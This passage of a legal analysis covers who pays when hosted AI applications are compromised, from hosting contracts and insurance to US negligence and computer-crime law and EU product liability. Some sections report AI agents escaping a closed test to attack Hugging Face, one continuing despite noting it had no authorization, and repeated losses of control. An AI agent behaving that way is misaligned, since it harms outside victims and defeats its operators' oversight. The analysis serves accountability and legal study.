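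| Modal, May 2026 | 12 months' fees | Claims about intellectual property or unlawful customer data; capped | After notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in emergencies | Not specified |
| Railway (enterprise), January 29, 2026 | 12 months' payments | Claims resulting from the customer's negligence, misconduct or unauthorized use; no cap | For attacks, security risks or illegal use, with notice where practical | Customer pays for use through access that Railway provided |
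| Vercel, undated | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims arising from the customer's breach, content or use; no cap | Can remove content for any reason, with limits in Europe | Customer answers for its account |

The cap applies only to losses that the contract doesn't exclude. All the platforms exclude indirect losses, such as the profit a customer would have made if its shop had stayed online. Railway also excludes "increased costs" and losses from a "breach of data or system security", which could cover most of what its customers lost in October. For many of them, this exclusion would matter more than the cap, because the charges for stolen AI use were small on average.

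Railway lifts both the exclusions and the cap for fraud, wilful misconduct and gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A customer might argue that letting a build credential give access to a scheduling system was grossly negligent, but Railway could point to its monitoring and quick response. Vercel's exceptions apply only to the customer's liability, which can be unlimited if the customer breaks Vercel's usage restrictions or owes an indemnity.

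AWS customers in the European Union get better terms than most. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) records a September 9, 2025 revision to the liability and indemnity sections that includes special terms for these customers. If AWS is grossly negligent, it cannot use its liability cap against them, and they do not have to indemnify it for the resulting losses.

AWS's indemnity is the broadest because it covers claims about activity under the customer's account even if the customer is not at fault. Modal's is much narrower. If Hugging Face had sued Modal over the July attack, Modal would have struggled to pass the claim on to its customer, because the agents' code was not data the customer had supplied. Even if the indemnity had applied, Modal could have recovered no more than twelve months' fees.

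Railway's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others to use" its services for unauthorized access. A customer who carelessly leaves an application open arguably allows an attack, though "allow" more naturally suggests that the customer knew about it. Under either reading, the policy gives Railway grounds to shut down a hijacked workload.

AWS can suspend a customer to protect "any third party", so its contract allows it to stop an attack on an outsider but does not require it to. The customer still owes any fees that AWS bills during a suspension. Railway accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

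Railway offers enterprise customers small credits for downtime. During its mistaken shutdown of February 11, a database that was down from 14:33 to 18:31 was unavailable for 0.59% of the month. That put its availability at 99.41%, just below the promised 99.5%, so the customer would get a credit of 10% of the monthly fee if it asked within 72 hours of discovering the outage. A customer on the same terms who was offline for two hours, as Atuin was, would get nothing. Railway might also argue that no credit is due because its terms exclude suspensions.

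### Who pays for an intruder's usage

Under AWS's terms, customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized". The terms make an exception for AWS's own breach, but that won't help a customer whose key leaked from another platform. This probably applies to the businesses whose stolen keys gave access to Bedrock, because AWS sells Bedrock under its customer agreement. The liability cap doesn't help them either, because it doesn't limit the fees they owe AWS. AWS also requires payment without deduction for a counterclaim, so the customer may have to pay the bill first and dispute it afterwards.

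If Vercel detects "anomalous use", it may immediately charge the customer's card for the fees so far. This protects Vercel against a customer who can't pay, but the customer could be charged before knowing about an intruder.

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that since September Google Cloud has been able to charge for a full month when it finds "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to get around usage limits. A thief who uses a stolen account to evade limits could make its owner look responsible. The owner should be able to argue that someone else committed the malfeasance, but would have to persuade Google.

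Modal's contract has no specific rule for an intruder's usage, and its liability cap doesn't state an exception for fees. A customer who usually spends $600 a year could therefore argue that it owes no more than $600 of a $20,000 bill run up by an intruder. Modal would reply that fees are the price of a service and that the cap covers only damages. A court might well agree with Modal. AWS avoids the argument by stating the exception in its contract.

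### A $50 customer and a $520,000 loss

Suppose a bakery pays $50 a month to host an ordering assistant. The contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, or $600. An intruder gets into the assistant, copies its AI key and runs up $20,000 in charges. The intruder also uses the bakery's workload to attack a clinic unconnected to the bakery or the platform, causing $500,000 in damage.

| Contract claim | If the bakery's code let the intruder in | If the platform's mistake did |
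|---|---|---|
| AI provider against the bakery | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Bakery against the platform | Probably nothing | At most $600 |
| Clinic against anyone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Platform against the bakery, after the clinic wins $500,000 from the platform | AWS's wording: $500,000. Railway's: $500,000 if the bakery was negligent. Modal's: at most $600 | AWS's wording: $500,000, unless the law prevents it. Railway's: probably nothing. Modal's: at most $600 |

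The AI provider has its own contract with the bakery, so the bakery owes the $20,000 no matter who lost the key. If the platform lost it, the bakery can ask the platform for compensation but will get at most $600, which is 3% of the charges. Under Vercel's formula, the maximum would be $300. The platform may owe nothing if the contract excludes this type of loss.

The cap applies to all the bakery's claims combined. If the clinic sued the bakery and won, the bakery would owe $520,000 in total and could still recover at most $600 from the platform.

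The clinic never agreed to these terms, and a contract generally binds only the parties who made it. The clinic therefore can't sue the platform for breaking a security promise to the bakery, and AWS states that its agreement gives outsiders no such rights. For the same reason, the $600 cap doesn't limit the clinic's claim. If the platform is responsible under law other than contract law, the clinic could recover the full $500,000 from it.

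The result could be different if the clinic hosted its own systems on the same platform. Its contract would have its own cap, which the platform would try to apply to the claim. The clinic could then recover less than a non-customer who suffered the same damage.

An unlimited indemnity from a small customer also gives the platform little protection, because the platform can collect only what the customer can pay. If a platform wins $500,000 from a bakery that pays $50 for hosting, it may collect very little and still bear most of the loss, and the claim could bankrupt the bakery.

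### What operators and AI developers promise

Some hosting contracts now cover agents that the customer runs. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud's October update extended its use restrictions to AI agents and the customer's indemnity to breaches involving them. Vercel's customers agree to be "legally bound" by what their agents do on their behalf, and to pay the resulting costs. An intruder's agent does not act on the customer's behalf, so this clause shouldn't apply to it. The outcome is less clear when an attacker tricks the customer's own agent into causing the damage.

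Companies that sell agents limit their responsibility too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for consequences of the customer's "acceptance of or failure to review" Devin's output. A customer who deploys Devin's code without checking it therefore has little chance of recovering losses from Cognition if the code lets an attacker in.

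Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 standard business terms, the operator promised to obey the developer's usage policies, which prohibit breaking into other people's systems. The operator also promised to indemnify the developer against certain claims, including those caused by violating these policies. The developer excluded indirect losses and limited most other liability to twelve months' fees. Both companies promised to defend business customers against some intellectual property claims, but this doesn't help somebody whose systems an agent has attacked.

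These promises give outsiders little protection. A criminal who breaks the usage policy has broken a promise to the AI developer. The developer can close the account, but the victim can't normally enforce the promise. In July, OpenAI ran the agents itself, so there was no separate operator to make such a promise. Developers of open-weight models usually supply them under a licence that disclaims liability.

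As worded, the indemnity in AWS's contract covers claims about activity under a customer's account even if the customer never authorized it. If a thief ran an agent on the bakery's stolen key, the bakery might have to pay for the thief's AI usage and then face a claim for damage to whatever the agent attacked.

### Refunds that the contracts do not require

After a breach, platforms sometimes pay more than their contracts require. Railway promised to cover stolen AI charges that providers would not refund, and Zeabur offered compensation for verified charges. Platforms have good commercial reasons to do this, since paying $740,000 may cost less than losing even a small share of their customers.

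Platforms' public promises to reimburse customers usually cover only losses that are easy to measure, such as AI charges, and the platform decides what evidence to accept and when to pay. These promises may be enforceable in some circumstances, but customers won't recover much if the platform runs out of money.

AI providers have more freedom to forgive charges on stolen keys than their terms suggest. Large cloud companies have often waived fraudulent charges case by case, usually after the customer has secured the account. A waiver costs a company less than the amount billed if it owns the computers and had spare capacity. OpenRouter, which declined to give refunds after the Railway theft, presumably has to pay the companies whose models it resells whether or not its customer pays. A customer's chance of a refund may therefore depend on whether a reseller issued the key.

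### Which insurance policies respond

The clinic may get its money soonest from its own insurer. A cyber policy typically covers the policyholder's own costs, such as investigating an attack and restoring data, as well as claims against the policyholder. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the clinic's right to sue. The bakery or the platform might then face an insurance company that can spend much more on lawyers than a small victim could.

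If the bakery has a cyber policy, the insurer would normally handle a claim by the clinic that the bakery's poor security caused the damage. Cover for the $20,000 in AI charges is less certain, because some insurers cover fraudulent use of computing services only as an optional extra, often with a low limit. Many insurers also exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by contract. The bakery could therefore be covered if the clinic sued it for $500,000, but not if the platform demanded the same amount under an indemnity.

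A platform would look to its technology liability policy, which covers claims that its services failed customers. Insurers often refuse to reimburse voluntary payments made without their consent, so a platform that announces generous refunds on the day of a breach may have to cover them itself.

### Exclusions for AI and for state attacks

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use optional standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance wording, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses probably have little immediate effect on hosting customers, because general liability policies already exclude many losses involving data. Similar wording in cyber policies would matter much more. An exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI might apply to an intruder's agent as well as to the policyholder's own chatbot.

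The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which would be difficult for most of the autumn attacks because there is so little evidence of who or what carried them out. Railway's customers might have more trouble claiming, since Railway says the attacker used AI agents. A victim's cover should not depend on whether the thief used a script or a language model. Customers would be better protected by a policy that expressly covers attacks carried out with AI.

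Many cyber insurers also exclude certain attacks by states, especially those that seriously disrupt a country. Amazon linked some of the first React2Shell attacks to Chinese state groups, while other attackers used the same flaw to mine cryptocurrency. Two customers with the same unpatched application could in principle have different cover depending on who attacked them. However, an ordinary theft of keys would rarely be disruptive enough for the usual exclusion to apply.

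### Many customers on one platform

An insurer can usually cover thousands of small businesses because they don't all have a fire in the same year. Spreading the risk this way doesn't work as well if they all depend on one hosting platform, because many of them could have losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims, costing $2 million, and will rarely have more than 130, costing $2.6 million. Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same platform, which has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that they all suffer the loss if it fails. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but in a year when the platform fails the insurer owes $200 million.

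The insurer can limit this risk by capping what it pays for one event, excluding failures of shared infrastructure or buying insurance of its own. Caps and exclusions leave customers with less cover when they all need it. Insuring customers on several platforms helps only if those platforms don't rent from the same cloud company. Until Google Cloud suspended Railway's account in May, for example, insurers may not have known that Railway's customers depended on Google.

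The October theft at Railway cost far less than this worst case, and most customers' losses were probably below the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first. An attacker who deleted the databases of 100,000 customers would create a different problem for insurers, because even a customer with no valuable keys could lose its business records and several days of income.

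## Liability in United States law

The platform's liability cap does not bind the clinic in the bakery example, but the clinic still needs a legal ground for making anyone pay. Its main option is a negligence claim, which seeks compensation for harm caused by carelessness. The clinic would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. State courts make most of this law, so it varies by state. No American court appears to have applied negligence law yet to an AI agent's attack through a hosted application.

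### Duties to strangers

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes a duty of care to the people it might hurt, but people usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so it falls more naturally under the first rule. An AI developer whose model a criminal misuses has a better argument that it owed the victim no duty of care, especially if the criminal first removed the model's safeguards.

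A customer who leaves an application open resembles a driver who leaves the keys in a car. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who had done so was not liable to a person the thief injured. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court allowed liability for a heavy truck that its users had left unlocked, with the keys inside, in an area where theft was likely. A hidden bug in the bakery's ordering assistant is closer to the car, while an endpoint that runs any stranger's code is more like the truck, because attackers constantly look for such endpoints and can do a lot of damage with them.

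The platform is further removed from the harm than the customer, since it neither wrote the application nor opened it to strangers. Its legal position gets worse once somebody reports that one of its machines is attacking them, because it then knows about the danger and can stop it. A contract that lets the platform suspend the customer shows that it had the power to act, but doesn't by itself create a duty to outsiders.

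A platform might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. That defence doesn't fit a claim about weak isolation very well, because the claim would concern how the platform ran its machines.

### What counts as careless

American courts often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm that it would prevent and *L* is the size of the harm.

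The customer in the earlier example had no financial reason to buy a $4 check, because a break-in would cost it only $100, though it would cost everyone else $1 million. The formula includes the outsiders' losses, so with a 2% chance of a break-in the expected loss is $20,002. If the check removed only a tenth of the risk, it would prevent about $2,000 of expected harm for $4, and skipping it would look careless. This matters only if the customer owed the outsiders a duty.

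Following common industry practice helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for having no working weather radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a platform that leaves outbound access open because its competitors do.

| Party | Evidence of carelessness | Its best reply |
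|---|---|---|
| Customer | It published an endpoint without a login, or ignored a warning to patch | The attacker would have used another machine |
| Platform | It left internal networks open between customers, or kept powerful keys where workloads could reach them | The customer let the attacker in, and the platform could not inspect every application |
| Operator | It ran agents with their safeguards off after earlier escapes | It had closed the routes it knew about and did not expect this one |
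| AI developer, when somebody else runs the agent | It released a model that it knew could break into systems, with weak safeguards | The operator broke its rules or removed the safeguards |

OpenAI would have trouble with the third reply. Its staff knew on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal service, and tests resumed two days later. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to an earlier warning in the ExploitGym paper of May 2026, which had co-authors from OpenAI. In that paper's tests, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 break-ins used a flaw other than the assigned one. This is weaker evidence than the events of July 5, since using an unassigned flaw inside a test is very different from attacking another company.

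### The intervening attacker

A customer or platform will argue that the attacker caused the harm. Somebody else's crime can break the legal link between carelessness and damage, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, logins exist to keep intruders out, so blaming an intruder is a weak defense for failing to require a login.

It may be harder to prove that the customer's carelessness made any difference. The customer on Modal could argue that OpenAI's agents had other ways to reach the internet and would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. Hugging Face's best answer would be that the agents needed a machine like the customer's to join Hugging Face's internal network.

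Victims of stolen keys have a different problem of proof, because a customer who stored the same key on three services has to show which service it was stolen from. Railway could not establish from its logs exactly which values its attacker took, so even a customer who kept a key only on Railway might have to rely on the timing of the misuse as evidence.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or another claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) states that AB 316 does not change federal criminal law.

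AB 316 matters most for OpenAI in the July case. It probably makes little difference to Modal or its customer, neither of which developed, modified or used the attacking AI in the ordinary sense. Both can still argue that the agent's operator was at fault.

### Purely financial losses

Courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. One careless act can cost so many people money that courts fear liability would have no sensible limit. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence, because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

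Most spillover from a hosting platform is financial, such as stolen AI usage, investigators' fees and lost sales. The clinic's $500,000 claim could be limited to the part it can connect to damaged equipment or injured patients. Courts disagree about whether deleted or corrupted data counts as damaged property. That question could decide the outcome if an agent wiped the clinic's records but left its computers working.

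The rule has exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed hospital employees to sue their employer for financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. But the hospital had required the employees to provide that data, whereas the clinic has no relationship with the bakery's platform.

California also lets people sue a larger business for roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving financial loss, if poor security led to the theft of certain unencrypted personal information. A theft affecting 10,000 people could therefore cost the business between $1 million and $8 million. A company whose only losses were AI charges could not sue under this statute, and the bakery is probably too small to be covered by it.

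### Dividing the damages

Suppose the clinic gets past all these obstacles, and a jury divides fault for the $500,000 as follows (the percentages are invented). Nobody can find the criminal who ran the agent, and the bakery has only $10,000.

| Party | Share of fault | Share of the loss | What the clinic collects if each party pays only its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal operator | 60% | $300,000 | $0 |
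| Bakery | 20% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Platform | 15% | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| AI developer | 5% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | 100% | $500,000 | $110,000 |

Many states limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault, so the clinic would recover $110,000. In California, a victim can collect all of its economic losses from any liable defendant. The platform and the AI developer would then have to cover the remaining $490,000. If they split it in proportion to their fault, the platform would pay $367,500, almost five times its own share. A defendant with money therefore has good reason to contest any finding of fault, even a small percentage.

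The victim's own carelessness can also reduce what it recovers. OpenAI could point out that both ways into Hugging Face's workers depended on flaws in Hugging Face's software. In most states this would at most reduce the award, unless Hugging Face was mostly to blame, in which case it would recover nothing. In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, any carelessness by the victim can defeat a negligence claim.

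### Capital One and Snowflake

Two groups of lawsuits have come closest to testing these questions against a cloud provider. Each arose from a theft that human hackers carried out without an AI agent.

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, broke into Capital One's systems and took its data. The bank's customers sued both Capital One and Amazon, arguing that Amazon knew how attackers could use its metadata service to obtain credentials and had not done enough about it. In September 2020 a federal court in Virginia dismissed some claims but let negligence claims proceed against both companies. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that the claims were plausible. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon. The court approved it in 2022, before any trial, and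 neither company admitted liability.

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024, hackers used stolen passwords to get into Snowflake customers' accounts, including those of AT&T and Ticketmaster. Mandiant investigated, notified roughly 165 potentially affected organizations, and found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The compromised accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code on a phone. Snowflake offered but did not require it, and has since made it the default for people logging in to new accounts.

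The victims sued both Snowflake and its customers, and a federal judicial panel sent the cases to a court in Montana for joint pretrial proceedings. In 2025, AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two separate breaches, including $28 million for the Snowflake breach. By the end of that year, several customers had settled, but no trial had decided whether Snowflake itself should have required the extra login step.

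The Snowflake case is closer to an open endpoint on Modal, because in both the platform offered a protection that the customer did not use. The Capital One case is closer to Zeabur, where the provider's own design helped the intruder go further. Neither case produced a ruling on whether the provider was negligent. Neither involved an outsider like Hugging Face, which had given the compromised customer no data and was attacked from that customer's workload.

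Plaintiffs often sue a company and its supplier together. In December 2025, for example, a California resident sued OpenAI and its data-analytics supplier, Mixpanel, over stolen names and email addresses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). The article mentions hackers but no AI agent.

There are no prominent reports of a lawsuit against Railway over the October theft. That may be because most customers probably lost little, Railway promised to cover AI charges, and its standard terms rule out class actions. The owners of the drained cryptocurrency wallets have more reason to sue, but they would first have to prove that the thieves got the wallet keys from Railway.

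### Does scanning a customer's code create a duty?

A platform that checks customers' applications for flaws may take on a new duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person who provides a protective service, even for free, can be liable for doing so carelessly. An outsider who suffers physical harm usually has to show that the careless service increased the risk, that the provider had taken over a duty the customer owed the outsider, or that somebody relied on the service.

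Suppose a platform advertises security scans and the bakery cancels its own $4 check as a result. If the platform carelessly misses an obvious flaw, the bakery is worse off for relying on the scan than if the platform had offered none. If the bakery would never have checked its code anyway, the missed flaw leaves it no worse off, and its claim is much weaker. Even a careful scan can miss flaws, so missing one doesn't prove carelessness.

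Finding a flaw and telling nobody is harder to defend, especially if the platform had promised to report what it found. But the traditional rule covers physical harm, so a victim with only financial losses would still face the same obstacle as before. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking against OpenAI, but the claim does not concern hosting or an attack by an agent.

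A platform can reduce this risk by stating exactly what it checks, how often, and whether it will follow up. The risk is a poor reason to avoid scanning and leave obvious flaws in place, because the limits on liability for negligent undertaking already protect a careful platform fairly well.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against breaking into computers. Prosecutors enforce it, and a victim can also sue, usually after showing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Investigation and repair costs count towards that amount, so purely financial harm is much less of an obstacle under the Act. It is harder to prove that the defendant had the state of mind the Act requires.

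One offence covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information. Another covers knowingly sending code or commands and intentionally causing damage by doing so. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a clinic intends the access, and using an agent instead of a script makes no difference. A company whose agents leave a closed test and attack a stranger probably did not intend the access or the damage.

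Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the offence of recklessly causing damage might cover a company that turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. But the wording they quote applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Their argument would therefore work only if a court found intent to access on some other basis.

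One agent recorded that it had no authorization to touch Hugging Face's systems, but continued anyway. If an employee had written that while doing the company's work, prosecutors could probably use it against the company, but an AI agent is not an employee. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI agents have no intentions and that responsibility belongs to the people or companies they act for, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Their argument helps identify who should answer for an agent's actions, but it doesn't establish the human intention that the CFAA requires.

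Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird suggest that this could matter if a company gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids finding out how the agent achieves it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case of this kind in Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system. The man may not have imagined that it would do this. OpenAI had more warning, but it would be hard to argue that it deliberately avoided the facts, because it investigated the July 5 incident and closed the routes it found.

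### Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm

Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the July attack differs from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the self-copying program in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. It spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

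Schneier is right that a harmless purpose is not a sufficient defence. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but the appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he had. They did have to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorization. Morris wrote the worm to get into other people's machines and released it himself, whereas OpenAI built a test that was supposed to keep its agents offline. This difference would probably defeat a prosecution, unless evidence emerges that somebody at OpenAI knew the agents were attacking outside companies and let them continue.

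Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car. This comparison has the same weakness, because Porsche meant to send the update to the car.

A law that punishes Morris's student experiment but not a company's much larger one may look unfair. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm. Such an offence would fit the July facts better than stretching the word "intentionally". Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Morris, treating his worm as a lucky accident that helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. But institutions can learn from an accident and still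 hold whoever caused it liable.

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI agents. The order could lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement.

The requirement also limits lawsuits by victims, who must prove a violation of the CFAA. A separate provision bars them from suing under the Act for negligent software design, so it is of little use against a careless AI developer. Amazon sued Perplexity over AI agents that entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission, but an appeals court ruled on August 5 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The ruling would not help an intruder who had no permission from anyone.

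### California's suit against OpenAI

California avoided the CFAA's intent problem by suing under state law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The first of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its agents also attacked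 foreign government databases containing health information. He accuses the company of withholding details of these incidents from investigators.

The second claim is public nuisance, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers many people. California courts have applied it to more than polluted rivers and blocked roads. In 2017 an appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. Bonta would similarly have to show that OpenAI's testing threatened the public, not just the few companies its agents attacked. The 80 losses of control could help show this if many of them reached outside systems.

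Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that Bonta also wants repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000 per defendant, while counting each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack would come to about $44 million. The penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would probably still need its own claim to recover the cost of its response.

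OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The point about other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But if the problem was widespread, it was also easier to foresee. OpenAI's own warnings in June and July are better evidence of what it should have known before the July attack than the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which those companies disclosed afterward.

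A public interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the nonprofit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, it will have to show that it lost money or property itself, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

### Who has to be told

Every American state requires companies to notify people after certain thefts of personal information. In California, since January 2026, a business that owns the data generally has 30 days from discovering the breach to tell affected residents. A business that only holds the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. If an attacker copies a bakery's customer list from a hosting platform, the platform tells the bakery and the bakery tells its customers. A clinic has separate duties under federal health privacy rules,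 which generally require it to notify patients within 60 days.

State breach-notification laws are written for information about people, so they don't cover stolen keys well. California's list of covered information includes medical records, government identity numbers, and usernames combined with passwords for online accounts. It probably doesn't include an API key for an AI service. A platform could lose 100,000 such keys without having to notify anyone under this law, though its contracts might require notice. If the thief uses a stolen database password to read a customer's records about people, the customer may have to notify those people, even though the platform lost the password.

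Notification laws also usually exempt encrypted data, but not if the thief has the means to decrypt it. A platform in Railway's position therefore could not rely on this exemption if the variables its attacker decrypted contained personal information.

A company attacked by someone else's workload may have no right to a warning. Modal's customer held no personal data belonging to Hugging Face, so California's breach law would not have required Modal to warn Hugging Face, even if Modal had noticed the agents. AI developers can also know about an intrusion before the victim does. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected its models' activity.

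California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of a loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, so an attack like the one in July may not qualify under that heading. Reporting an incident to the state also does not warn the victim. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask their hosting providers whether their contracts require notice when an incident elsewhere on a shared platform affects the company. Such a clause would help a customer learn about an attack that came from another customer, but a company in Hugging Face's position may have no contract with the platform.

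## Liability and security duties in European Union law

European Union law helps consumers harmed by a compromised application far more than it helps companies. The Product Liability Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give victims a right to compensation. The NIS2 Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act mainly require companies to secure their systems and report incidents, and regulators enforce them with fines. Regulations such as the GDPR apply directly in all 27 member states, but directives take effect through national laws, which states can be late to pass.

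### Software as a product

The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, so it does not apply to any of the attacks described so far. A 1985 directive that does not mention software still governs older products, unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date, and an ordinary security patch would not count as a substantial modification.

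Germany's parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a country passes its law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can.

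Software, including AI systems, is a product under the directive whether people install it or use it over the internet. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. So does a business that has software designed for it and offers it to the public, even for free. The bakery in the earlier example could therefore be the manufacturer of its ordering assistant.

The directive exempts free open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the bakery builds a volunteer's free component into its assistant and the component is defective, the bakery, not the volunteer, is liable.

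The hosting platform's liability is less certain. The directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if a product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer agreed to the connection. Hosting seems to fit that description, but the directive's examples are services such as traffic data for a navigation system, and it expressly excludes internet access. A court could reasonably treat hosting as closer to traffic data or to internet access.

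A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a security flaw can be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This describes an AI agent quite well. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI would have had this defence for them even under the new rules.

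### Which losses count

Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim under the directive. They don't have to have bought or used the product, so a stranger whom an attacker harms through the bakery's assistant could sue. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy.

Suppose an attacker uses a defective commercial application to harm several people and a clinic.

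| Victim | Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Parent without a backup | €400 to recover deleted family photos | €400 |
| Parent with a free backup | The same photos, restored at no cost | Nothing |
| Patient injured when the clinic's systems fail | Medical costs and lost income | Both |
| Hobbyist whose AI key the attacker stole | €2,000 in AI charges | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial |
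| Self-employed designer | €5,000 to recreate clients' files | Nothing, because the data was for work |
| Clinic | €500,000 in investigation and repairs | Nothing, because it is not a natural person |

The designer could claim for a damaged laptop used for both work and private purposes, but not for data on it that was used for both. Small claims are now easier to bring, because the directive drops the €500 that victims of property damage previously had to bear. If 10,000 parents each lost €400, their claims would total €4 million, and a consumer organisation could sue on behalf of all of them where national law allows it.

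Like the clinic, Hugging Face would have to rely on national laws about fault. French law compensates purely financial losses fairly readily, while German law usually requires something more, such as the breach of a law meant to protect the victim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Easier proof, and the attacker's part

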